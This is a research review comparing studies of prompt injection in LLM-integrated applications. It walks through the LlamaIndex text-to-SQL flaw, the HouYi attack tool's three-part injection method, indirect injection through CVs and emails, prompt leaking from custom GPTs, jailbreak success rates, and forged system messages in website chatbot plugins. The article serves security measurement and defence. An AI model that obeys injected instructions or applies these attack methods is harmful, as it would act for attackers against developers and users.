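# Measuring vulnerabilities in deployed LLM-integrated applications: academic studies compared with bounty and CVE data

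## How LLM-integrated applications fail and how the failures are counted

An LLM-integrated application is software that sends user or outside content to a large language model (LLM) and then shows, stores or acts on the reply. Examples include customer service chatbots, email summarisers and assistants that answer questions from a company database. The model only produces text. The software around it turns that text into a web page, a file or a command, and most of the security risk arises there.

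Since 2023, academic groups have tested many LLM-integrated applications for security flaws, and the published rates range from under 2% of code repositories to 86% of applications. Public vulnerability databases, and programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, show a different mix of problems. The results differ partly because one flaw can have several names and "how vulnerable" can refer to several different numbers. A well-documented flaw in LlamaIndex, an open-source library that connects language models to data, illustrates both problems.

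### One request, step by step

LlamaIndex has a text-to-SQL module that translates questions in English into SQL, the language most databases use for commands. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, traces a request through one of the module's components, NLSQLRetriever, as one case among 221 flaws collected from 50 applications.

The user types a question, such as what each product's total sales were. The component puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps. The template contains instructions to write a database query using only the listed tables. LlamaIndex also fills in the type of SQL the database accepts and a description of the tables. The user controls only the question, but the model receives everything as one continuous text.

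The model replies with a SQL command. For the sales question, this is a SELECT statement, which reads data without changing it. Code called a parser extracts the command from the reply and passes it to a function that runs it on the database.

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how a similar chatbot gets from the query to an answer using LangChain, another library of this kind. LangChain cuts off the model's first response right after the query, because the model would otherwise go on to generate made-up results. It then adds the database's results to the prompt and calls the model again to write a reply for the user.

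Suppose the user types a sentence that tells the model to ignore its instructions and delete a table. The model writes the DROP TABLE command, so the user doesn't need to know SQL. The parser extracts the command, and the database deletes the table. No step between the model and the database checks whether a person asking questions should be able to run that command.

Security researchers call the function that runs the command a sink, meaning a function that does harm if an attacker controls its input. The route through the source code from the model's reply to the sink is called a taint path, because "taint" is the usual word for data that a program should not trust. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the same pattern beyond databases, in web pages, operating-system commands and requests to internal servers. If the sink runs program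 code, the result can be remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs their own code on the application's server over a network.

The amount of damage depends on settings outside the library. If the chatbot's database account is read-only, a DROP TABLE command fails. Pedro and colleagues gave their test chatbot full database permissions, and they list tighter permissions among their defences.

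### Direct injection, indirect injection and prompt leaking

The sentence that deleted the table is a prompt injection, which is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is a direct injection because the attacker typed it into the application.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the application reads, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attack works without the candidate accessing the system or the recruiter who runs it doing anything unusual.

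Database chatbots also have this problem, because of the second call to the model. Pedro and colleagues built a job-advertisement site where anyone could post a vacancy through a web form. Text planted in a vacancy reached the model when another user asked the chatbot about jobs, and it changed the answer. In a version of the chatbot that could run several queries for one question, planted text could also lead the model to write further database commands. A tester who only types into the chat window would miss both attacks.

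Prompt leaking means getting an application to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) rate its impact as low when the instructions contain only general guidance on behaviour, and much higher when they contain passwords or private data. A study that counts every leaked prompt as a successful attack therefore mixes trivial cases with serious ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. The two overlap, but jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools produces only forbidden text.

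### One flaw, several names

The LlamaIndex flaw has a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), dates from 22 January 2024 and covers five LlamaIndex components in versions up to 0.9.34. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that issued the number, listed no weakness type. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later classified the flaw as SQL injection, which is entry CWE-89 in a standard catalogue of weakness types that MITRE also maintains.

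CISA added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which bases scores on a fixed set of questions. CISA judged that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or another user's help, and could severely damage the secrecy, correctness and availability of the data. In practice, whether an attacker needs an account depends on how each company deploys the library. The score also doesn't reflect how many applications use the module.

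SQL injection is a reasonable label, but other labels fit the same flaw:

- MITRE's *CWE-1427* is the catalogue's entry for prompt injection. It covers prompts built in such a way that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's directions, and the LlamaIndex template is a clear case. MITRE added the entry in November 2024, ten months after the CVE came out.
- MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers applications that fail to check a model's output. That fits too, but MITRE discourages analysts from using it for real flaws and directs them to older types such as code injection.
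- OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, has a category for unsafe use of model output. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes SQL written by a model among its examples.
- The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), describes the flaw as one in the software supply chain, since other companies take it in along with the library.

These names refer to different points on the request path. "Prompt injection" refers to the point where the user's words enter the template, "improper output handling" to the missing check on the reply, and "SQL injection" to the database call. The AVID (2026) entry for a related LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-12911, combines two of the names, describing "SQL injection via prompt injection".

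Specialists disagree about which point matters most. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian emphasize the sink. In their analysis, the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE similarly compares many such cases to second-order SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text sits harmlessly in storage until a program builds a command from it.

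David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent ordinary SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats user input only as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

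The LlamaIndex case partly supports his objection. In text-to-SQL, the model writes the entire command, so the developer has no fixed command to protect and the standard fix for SQL injection does not apply. But the two camps give similar practical advice. David C wants firm limits, outside the model, on what an application can do, and a read-only database account is such a limit. The label matters more for counting, because a tester who gets the model to write the DROP TABLE command records a successful prompt injection, while an analyst who reads the CVE record counts a SQL injection.

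### How a flaw enters the records

Many flaws in open-source software also appear in a security advisory, a published notice of a vulnerability in a software package. The advisories in these studies mostly come from GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. According to *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), a GitHub advisory gives the affected package and versions, a severity rating, a description, CWE types and any CVE number, but has no field for whether a language model was involved. For example, GitHub correctly labels a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package, as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack works through prompt templates.

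One flaw can also have several identifiers. OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists a GitHub identifier and a Python-package identifier for the LlamaIndex flaw alongside its CVE. AVID has assigned it a fourth. Anyone who merges these databases without matching the identifiers will count the flaw more than once.

Other flaws never reach the records. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and that scope determines what people bother to report. When someone reported the text-to-SQL problem to LlamaIndex, a developer replied that such features will always be open to exploits and that people who build on them must use them safely. According to Shen and colleagues, the developer added that "SQL vulnerabilities are generally not eligible for bounty or CVE". MITRE still issued a CVE. The rule also seems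 to have had exceptions, since AVID's entry for the related flaw links to a report on huntr, a bug bounty platform.

### Four quantities

Suppose 100 companies each build a chatbot on the flawed LlamaIndex module. Ninety connect it to the database with an account that can delete tables, and ten use a read-only account. The table shows what different researchers would report if they all did their work correctly.

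| Quantity | What it measures | Usual source | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility rate | Share of tested applications in which a given attack worked | Attacks on running applications | 90% for table deletion |
| Flaws per application | Flaws found, divided by applications examined | Source code analysis, audits, flaw reports grouped by project | 1 |
| Vulnerability mix | Share of recorded vulnerabilities that belong to each type | CVE records, security advisories, bug bounty reports | One more SQL injection record |
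| Real attacks | Attempts or successes against systems in use | Incident reports, logs from live systems | Unknown |

The susceptibility rate depends heavily on the sampling frame, the list from which a study drew its applications. A list of database chatbots will produce a different figure from a list of writing aids. The rate also depends on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran five attack scenarios against one purpose-built application with seven models in turn, and susceptibility varied substantially between models. Models can also answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so a single failed attack is weak evidence of safety. MITRE's guidance on prompt injection recommends repeating each test several times.

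Most attacks on commercial products are black-box tests, in which the tester has no access to the source code. White-box testing, which uses the source code, can find taint paths that no one would find from a chat window. But the share of repositories with a taint path is not a susceptibility rate, because an attacker may be unable to reach the path in a running product, or a setting such as the read-only account may make it harmless.

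Counts of flaws per application depend on which applications are studied and how the flaws are counted. The collection by Shen and colleagues averages about 4.4 flaws per application, but they chose the 50 projects with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and counted flaws that someone had already reported. Popular projects attract more people looking for flaws. The average also doesn't show how the flaws are spread, and a few projects could account for most of them. In the example of the 100 chatbots, an auditor could fairly report either one flaw in each application or a single flaw in the library they share.

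The way vulnerabilities are labelled can determine the measured mix of types. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed 19 records under the prompt injection CWE in August 2026. The matching page, *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, listed 27,427. The larger figure covers software of every kind, and the prompt injection entry is less than three years old, so we can infer very little about LLM-integrated applications from the ratio. By contrast, Shifat and colleagues read 100 advisories on LLM-related packages, assigned OWASP's categories by hand, and found prompt injection in 18%.

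None of these three quantities measures how often attacks happen. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an adversary's intentional act. CVE records have a field for known exploitation. For the LlamaIndex flaw, CISA entered "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration exists but CISA had no evidence of attacks. In August 2026 Amazon disclosed a flaw in its Strands Agents Tools through which a prompt injection could run operating-system commands. CISA entered "none" for exploitation, although the flaw's severity score was 8.8.

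Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications, but it would not have made the list by number of recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That may be true, but labelling could also lower the count, since a prompt injection that ends in a deleted table can be recorded as SQL injection.

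## Prompt injection tests on commercial applications

The 86% figure at the top of the published range comes from 2023, when Liu and colleagues attacked 36 commercial products with HouYi, a tool they built to generate prompt injections automatically. They last revised their paper in December 2025, but the results describe 2023 products and models, and HouYi relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The study is still useful because they attacked real products and because later researchers have defined success almost as broadly.

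### Why simple attacks mostly failed

Liu and colleagues began with a pilot on ten applications, two each from business analysis, chatbots, writing assistants, code assistants and creative generation. They tried three well-known attacks. The first only added an unrelated request, the second put special characters such as line breaks before the request to make the developer's text look finished, and the third told the model to disregard what came before. They combined each attack with three different requests and ran every combination five times on each application.

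Only 13 of the 90 combinations of application, attack and request ever worked. Twelve were on two chatbots, where two of the three requests worked with every attack. The other was on a code assistant, and none worked on the remaining seven applications.

This was partly because developers had wrapped the user's words in long, specific instructions, so the model treated an injected command as material to work on. A tool for writing product descriptions, for example, might write one based on the attacker's request instead of carrying it out.

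The software around the model could also make an attack fail. Some applications displayed output only if it was in a fixed format. An attack on the code assistant could succeed once the researchers also asked for the answer in the expected format, which suggests that the model had been following the injected instructions but the web page had not shown the result. Other applications worked in several steps, each with a time limit, and a long answer to an injected prompt could exceed that limit.

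### How HouYi works

HouYi's design borrows from SQL injection, in which an attacker types characters that end the developer's command early and then starts a new one. English has no character that reliably ends an instruction, so HouYi searches for wording that has the same effect in each application.

The tool first sends the application example questions from the product's documentation and records the answers. A language model then reads the question-answer pairs and infers the application's purpose, the kind of question it is meant to answer and the format of its replies.

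HouYi then assembles an input in three parts. The first part looks like ordinary use, so the application will accept the input and display the reply. The second part, the separator, makes the original task seem complete, for example by switching languages or adding a natural follow-up. The third part is the attacker's request, kept short and worded to suit the application's usual format.

After each attempt, GPT-3.5-turbo judges whether the reply carried out the request. If it didn't, HouYi changes the first two parts and tries again. Once an attempt succeeds, HouYi keeps those parts and moves on to the next request. The tool therefore adapts over many attempts at each application, whereas the pilot attacks had fixed wording.

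Liu and colleagues also ran versions of HouYi with only one type of separator each, to find out which types mattered. The version with only special characters found the fewest vulnerable applications, and the version with separators based on meaning found the most. The version that switched languages found one vulnerable application that the other two missed.

### Thirty-one of 36 applications

For the main test, Liu and colleagues kept the ten pilot applications and added 26 from Supertools, an online directory of AI products. They chose products that actually used a language model and were open to the public without a waiting list. The sample ranged from Notion, a workspace product with over 20 million users, to a chatbot offering Buddhist wisdom. Writing aids and general chatbots were common. Companies' internal tools could not have appeared in such a directory.

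The researchers connected HouYi to each product's programming interface and gave it five goals:

- reveal the developer's hidden prompt
- write a short program unrelated to the product
- add a set word to the end of a reply
- write a spam email asking people to register on a website
- persuade users to give their age

They ran each attack prompt five times, and a person checked every result. Attacks that only caused a server error did not count.

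HouYi succeeded on 31 of the 36 applications, or 86.1%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 94%. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, the writing assistant Writesonic and Parea, a product that rewrites users' prompts. HouYi broke eight of the ten pilot applications, including five that had resisted every simple attack. Changing the attack thus raised the susceptibility rate for the same ten products from 30% to 80%.

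Liu and colleagues suggest why the five remaining applications resisted HouYi. Three used models specialised for tasks such as storytelling or customer service. A learning game parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it. The fifth, a meditation app, passed the text to a speech model. The researchers thought a more carefully designed prompt might still work on the meditation app, so an application that resisted HouYi may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

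The researchers also tested HouYi against six defences that developers recommended at the time, such as placing the user's input between two copies of the instructions or having a second model screen it. HouYi got past all six, but they give no success rates for these tests.

### What counts as a successful injection

Liu and colleagues called an application vulnerable if an attack achieved any of the five goals at least once. They also published the number of successes for each goal, so readers can recount how many of the 36 applications were vulnerable under stricter rules.

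| Rule for calling an application vulnerable | Applications | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal worked at least once | 31 | 86% |
| Wrote the unrelated program in all five tries | 29 | 81% |
| Every goal that applied worked in all five tries | 27 | 75% |
| Revealed its hidden prompt at least once | 13 | 36% |
| Gave the attacker another user's data | Not tested | – |

Requiring consistent results lowers the rate only slightly, while the choice of attack goal affects it much more. Prompt leaking did not apply to 18 of the 31 vulnerable applications, in some cases because the product had no conventional hidden prompt to reveal.

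An attacker who can make an application write an unrelated program gets free use of a model that the developer pays for. Liu and colleagues estimated that this could cost Parea $259.20 a day. They assumed that someone would send 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text) through the product every minute, all day, at 2023 prices. The figure is an upper limit on the cost of abuse, and nobody observed such a loss.

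The leaked prompts could matter more, since a competitor might copy a product from its instructions. The prompt that HouYi extracted from Writesonic contained instructions to favour the company's own products and to refer users to customer support when the chatbot couldn't answer, but no passwords or customer data. Liu and colleagues built a copy of the product from this prompt and found that the two gave similar answers, but their example was a question about the capital of the United States, which almost any chatbot would answer the same way.

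A black-box tester can't tell a real hidden prompt from one the model has made up, so Liu and colleagues asked the vendors. Nine of the 13 applications that revealed a prompt belong to vendors who confirmed a vulnerability. For the other four, the only evidence that the prompt is real is the text itself.

In the HouYi tests, the attacker typed the injection into their own session. The goal of persuading users to give their age would not have exposed anyone else's data, because the application would have asked only the attacker. None of the five goals involved reading another customer's data or acting in another customer's account. The result is strong evidence that developers in 2023 could not keep a model to its task, but weak evidence about harm to users.

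HouYi's rule resembles the definition in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), under which an attack aims to make an application carry out any task the attacker chooses. That definition assumes the attacker has tampered with the data the application processes. The attacker and the user were the same person in the HouYi tests, but they are different people in one of the paper's examples, software that screens job applicants, so even a harmless-looking change to its output can hurt someone.

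Other researchers have shown that injections can be used against other users. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, built a website that stole the chat history of anyone who asked OpenAI's GPT-4 system to open it, without needing access to the victim's account. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's assistant through emails and calendar invitations. Google asked for 90 days to respond and added defences, including extra confirmation steps for sensitive actions. Both are case studies of a single company's product, so neither gives a rate comparable with 86%.

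*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers define success and state whether a percentage counts single answers or requests that succeeded at least once in several attempts. These rules were written for jailbreaks, but they would also help with prompt injection tests. AI companies have the same problem. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection figures that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published in 2026 and found that no two companies measured the same thing, according to *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics*.

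### Real prompts on laboratory models

In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, a much larger study than HouYi, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation of 37 real-world applications. Unlike the HouYi study, theirs did not attack any of the applications live. Thirty of the 37 are hidden prompts from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Cui and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public collection of more than 200. The other seven are standard laboratory tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction.

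To avoid harming real products, the researchers rebuilt each application by giving its prompt to a model they ran or accessed themselves. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, and later repeated the main tests on GPT-5-mini. The rebuilt applications had no tools, so a successful attack could only change the text of a reply.

Cui and colleagues wrote or collected 185 tasks for an attacker to inject. The model companies' usage policies permitted 86 of them, such as solving an equation, and prohibited 99, such as promoting a fake antivirus program. The researchers combined each task with 21 attack wordings, five simple and 16 complex. Most of the complex ones were role-plays and tricks from public collections. Trying every combination once on each of 37 applications takes 143,745 queries per model.

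There were too many replies for people to check, so GPT-4o-mini judged them, counting a reply as a success if it was relevant to the injected task and did not refuse it. The judge was right on 92% of 100 test examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. That is accurate enough to detect large differences, but small ones could come from the judge's mistakes.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three original models.

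| Injected task and attack wording | 30 real prompts | 7 laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted task, simple wording | 62.3% | 36.8% |
| Permitted task, complex wording | 42.7% | 18.0% |
| Prohibited task, simple wording | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Prohibited task, complex wording | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Across all settings, attacks succeeded in 32.2% of attempts on Mixtral, 28.0% on Llama 3, 24.2% on GPT-5-mini and 16.6% on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini mainly because it was more likely to carry out harmless injected tasks.

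These rates are far below 86% partly because they are percentages of attempts rather than of applications. The spam detector was one of the most resistant tasks, but about 6% of attempts against it succeeded on Llama 3. HouYi counts an application as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeds, so the spam detector would count as vulnerable under that rule.

#### Are real applications more vulnerable?

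Cui and colleagues conclude that real applications are more vulnerable than those in research settings. The gap is large on every model they tested. On GPT-5-mini, for example, 28.3% of attack attempts succeeded with the real prompts, compared with 6.6% with the laboratory tasks.

They attribute this to how open-ended many real prompts are. The most vulnerable prompt on Llama 3 set up an anime girlfriend, a companion chatbot with no fixed subject. In one test, the user asked about her favourite anime, and the injected text was a request to analyse electric car sales. The chatbot answered the request about cars, and the judge recorded a successful attack. The same injection failed against the spam detector, which could only reply "spam" or "not spam".

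It is debatable whether the chatbot's response was wrong, since its prompt did not forbid questions about cars and a user could reasonably have asked one. Cui and colleagues describe the injected text as coming from outside content, but in their worked examples it directly follows the user's own question in the same message, so the model had little chance of telling the two apart. One of their five simple "attacks" consists only of the injected task, and it was the most effective of all 21 attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

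Some of the gap probably reflects how success is defined. An open-ended application scores as more vulnerable because fewer tasks are clearly off limits. The real prompts with narrow jobs support this reading. One that converted technical commands into a standard format had a low attack success rate, much like the laboratory tasks. The rate seems to depend on how tightly the developer defined the job, and real prompts tend to define it loosely.

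The result still matters. If the text about cars had been an advertisement planted on a web page, it would be a real problem for the chatbot to follow it. Some prohibited tasks of that kind often worked. On GPT-5-mini, an instruction to tease a "major announcement" that was really an ordinary update succeeded in 48.9% of attempts. However, 32% of prohibited requests never worked on Llama 3, and 29% never worked on GPT-4o-mini.

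The finding that simple wordings beat complex ones also needs care. Simple attacks mostly failed in HouYi's pilot, but the two results can both be right because the tests differed. The rebuilt applications lacked the output formats and time limits that had blocked attacks on real products, and the judge read the model's raw reply. The complex wordings were also mostly generic, whereas HouYi fitted its wording to each application.

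Cui and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside Llama 3 by measuring how much of the model's attention stayed on the original instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the real prompts held more attention than the laboratory tasks (0.69 against 0.63). Under attack, both fell to almost the same level, so the real prompts lost more. But complex wordings drew away more attention than simple ones and succeeded less often, so lost attention can't be the whole explanation.

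#### Results for defences

Cui and colleagues tested defences on all 37 applications with a smaller set of 37 injected tasks. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded. StruQ and SecAlign retrain the model to ignore commands in untrusted text, so they could be tested only on Llama 3, whose weights are public.

| Defence | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 19.3% |
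| Instruction to ignore unrelated requests | 24.3% | 6.3% |
| Rewording the input first | 23.1% | 19.7% |
| Marking outside text with special characters | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| SecAlign | 8.3% | – |
| StruQ | 0.5% | – |
| Encoding outside text | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The encoding method converts outside text into a code, so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. It stopped nearly every attack, but the models often failed to decode the text and gave meaningless answers.

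A simple instruction to ignore unrelated requests cut the attack success rate by two thirds on GPT-4o-mini but by less than a fifth on Llama 3. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so its value depends mostly on the model behind the product. StruQ performed very well, but with SecAlign a tenth of attacks on the real prompts still worked, and the model sometimes filled its replies with repeated characters.

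Cui and colleagues also tested InjecGuard, a separate program that screens input before it reaches the model. It missed 19.3% of attacks overall. It caught nearly all attacks with some wordings but missed more than 70% with four others, so an attacker who can try several wordings would soon find one of the four.

### Newer tests on live products

Nobody appears to have repeated the HouYi tests with current models, either on the original 36 products or on a similar mix of commercial products. Liu and colleagues warned that some of their findings would stop being reproducible as vendors added protections and changed models, so the 86% rate can't be assumed to hold for today's applications.

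*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used a modified version of HouYi to test models directly rather than through commercial products. The researchers replaced the tool's automatic scoring, which they found costly and often inaccurate. This casts some doubt on the feedback loop in the 2023 tests. People checked the successful attacks in those tests, so false positives are unlikely to have raised the 86%, but inaccurate scoring could have led HouYi to miss attacks that worked.

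*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat, but it covers only one of the five goals. The researchers tried to extract hidden prompts from 1,200 live applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, and sent each query ten times. If they couldn't ask the developer whether a leak was real, they counted it only when at least seven of the ten replies contained consistent text and two reviewers agreed.

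Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their hidden prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About half of the leaked prompts included an instruction not to reveal them. The overall rate is much higher than HouYi's 36%, but unlike these applications, many of those in HouYi's tests had no hidden prompt to leak.

Yang and colleagues also found that every leaked prompt revealed how its application worked, but only 1.6% (about 17 applications) exposed access secrets such as passwords for other services. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key for a paid mapping service. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four vendors gave no rating.

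Commercial security testers report lower figures. BreachLock, a company that carries out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), found prompt injection in 28% of the AI applications it tested, according to Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026). Clients who pay for such tests are not a random sample. Professional testers may also not count an application as vulnerable if it merely answers an off-topic question, which would explain part of the difference from HouYi.

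Among the live tests, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest definition of success. The researchers attacked 63 applications that manage a user's email. They set up a victim's account with invented messages and sent it an email containing an indirect injection. Data theft counted only if a particular private message arrived in the attacker's inbox. Other attacks counted as successful if the application deleted chosen emails, sent a phishing message to the victim's contact, or showed the victim a false message.

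In controlled trials, older attacks that tried to override the application's instructions succeeded only 4.6% to 8.1% of the time. The researchers then designed an attack based on how email software reports technical problems, which succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). It also hijacked all 63 applications, usually within two attempts, and 57 of them acted without asking the user for confirmation. Of the 67 vendors the researchers contacted, 22 acknowledged the risk, and the findings have led to 16 CVEs.

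A false message was enough to count as a success, so success against all 63 applications does not mean that 63 mailboxes were stolen. But each of the four outcomes harms someone other than the attacker, and none of HouYi's tests demonstrated such harm. The sample also differs from HouYi's because every application in it could read a mailbox and many could send or delete messages.

The gap between old and new attacks is as wide on coding agents and other assistants that can use tools. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 trials on each of nine production agents. Plain injected commands led to a real action in at most 3% of trials, while a reworded form of the same commands succeeded in 43% to 83%.

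## Prompt injection tests on custom GPTs and website chatbots

Custom GPTs and website chatbots are much simpler than coding agents, but there are far more of them. A custom GPT is ChatGPT with its creator's instructions and sometimes uploaded files or links to outside services. Many website chatbots use a plugin that connects the site to a commercial model, and the owner fills in the instructions. Applications of each kind work in almost the same way, so researchers can send identical prompts to thousands of them.

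### Leaked instructions in the GPT Store

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested 216 custom GPTs soon after OpenAI introduced them. OpenAI had made 16 of these, and the other 200 came from an online directory. The researchers extracted the hidden instructions from 210 of the GPTs, making up to three attempts on each. All six failures were on GPTs that could not run code.

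The researchers also obtained developers' uploaded files from all 24 GPTs they tried. These files can include private documents, so leaking them is potentially more serious than leaking instructions. An OpenAI interface made the attack easier by returning file names and sizes that the normal page did not show. This exposure was an ordinary access flaw, not a prompt injection, and OpenAI fixed it around the time the paper came out.

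Two later studies are much larger. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei and Xue (2025) first asked each GPT openly for its instructions, then disguised the request as another task, such as translation. If both failed, they asked the GPT over several turns to help them build a similar chatbot. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) sent each GPT only one prompt asking for its instructions.

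| Study | Sampling frame | GPTs tested | Attempts | Leaked instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Online directory, plus 16 GPTs by OpenAI | 216 | Up to three | 97.2% |
| Wei and Xue | GPT Store, across categories and levels of use | 10,000 | Several prompts | 98.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Random sample from a list of 349,000 GPTs | About 4,650 | One prompt | 92.9% |

Ogundoyin and colleagues describe their results as covering 14,904 GPTs, but their counts by category add up to 4,648. Most of the 14,904 fell into two catch-all groups, "Other" and "None", and they tested only 200 GPTs from each.

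Leaks from custom GPTs are unusually easy to recognise because OpenAI begins every GPT's hidden instructions with the same text. A reply that starts with this text is unlikely to be invented. However, Yu and colleagues sometimes received only OpenAI's opening, without the developer's text, and had to try again. Checking only for the opening would count those replies as leaks. Wei and Xue repeated their attacks and compared the results. Ogundoyin and colleagues scored each reply 1 or 0 but do not explain how they decided.

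Telling a GPT to keep its instructions secret provides little protection. In Wei and Xue's tests, the basic attacks succeeded against 77.5% of GPTs with some defence. Longer defences worked better, especially those that included examples of suspicious requests and set replies for refusing them.

Persistence also affects whether an attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues added a popular defensive prompt to four test GPTs, and four of the authors tried to break each one within ten queries. Three of them failed to extract the instructions from a GPT that could not run code, but the fourth succeeded on the ninth query. All four succeeded on the other three GPTs.

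### Rates for seven attacks

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried six other attacks, again with one prompt each. The table shows the share of GPTs they counted as vulnerable to each, along with the lowest and highest rates among the store's categories.

| Attack | Overall | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play asking how to make an explosive | 96.5% | 90.6% (images) | 98.7% (programming) |
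| Revealing hidden instructions | 92.9% | 88.5% (images) | 95.3% (programming) |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.2% | 87.3% (lifestyle) | 96.6% (writing) |
| Writing a message to steal a login | 80.1% | 53.5% (other) | 93.8% (productivity) |
| Writing a program that records keystrokes | 69.5% | 39.1% (images) | 88.3% (programming) |
| Listing piracy sites "to avoid" | 51.4% | 36.6% (lifestyle) | 62.0% (none) |
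| Adopting a persona with no restrictions | 6.0% | 2.0% (education) | 19.3% (images) |

Most of these tests are jailbreaks, so they test OpenAI's model more than the developer's instructions. The rates also depend heavily on how responses were scored, which is not explained. In the role-play test, for example, a GPT could play the character without giving any usable detail about explosives, and it is unclear whether that counted as a success.

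A custom GPT's category has little effect on whether it leaks its instructions but a large effect on whether it produces harmful code. Programming GPTs may write malicious programs more readily simply because they are built to write programs.

The researchers also ranked GPTs by popularity, using conversations, ratings and reviews. Less popular GPTs were slightly more vulnerable. Vulnerability rates ranged from 0.6% to 99.3% in the most popular group and from 1.9% to 98.2% in the least popular, depending on the attack and category.

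Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's standard models, and each model failed between one and three of the seven tests. None failed the phishing test, which 91% of custom GPTs failed. They conclude that customisation weakens security. They may be right, but the paper reports only one yes-or-no result for each model and attack, and some of the standard models were newer than the GPTs. The test for leaked instructions is also a poor comparison, because the prompt asked for text that OpenAI puts at the start of custom GPTs.

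### Design faults in website chatbots

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that small organisations use to add a chatbot to a website. Seven work only with WordPress, and ten work with any site. The study excludes products for large companies, such as Zendesk.

To find sites with these plugins, they searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 10,417. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. In a check of 200 sites, only 125 had a working chatbot.

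#### Forged conversations

Chat software labels each message with a role: "system" for the site owner's instructions, "user" for the visitor's messages, and "assistant" for the chatbot's replies. AI companies train models to give system messages priority over user messages, which makes it harder for a visitor to override the owner's instructions.

Eight plugins undermine this protection. With each new message, the visitor's browser also sends the conversation so far, and the plugin does not check that this history is genuine. A visitor can therefore edit the request to include a reply the chatbot never gave. In seven of the eight, a visitor can also add a system message, which the model treats as coming from the owner.

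These eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the 10,417 sites. Site owners had little chance of noticing an attack, because the plugins' dashboards did not show forged messages. The well-known fix is for a plugin to keep the history on its own server or sign each genuine message so that it can detect forgeries.

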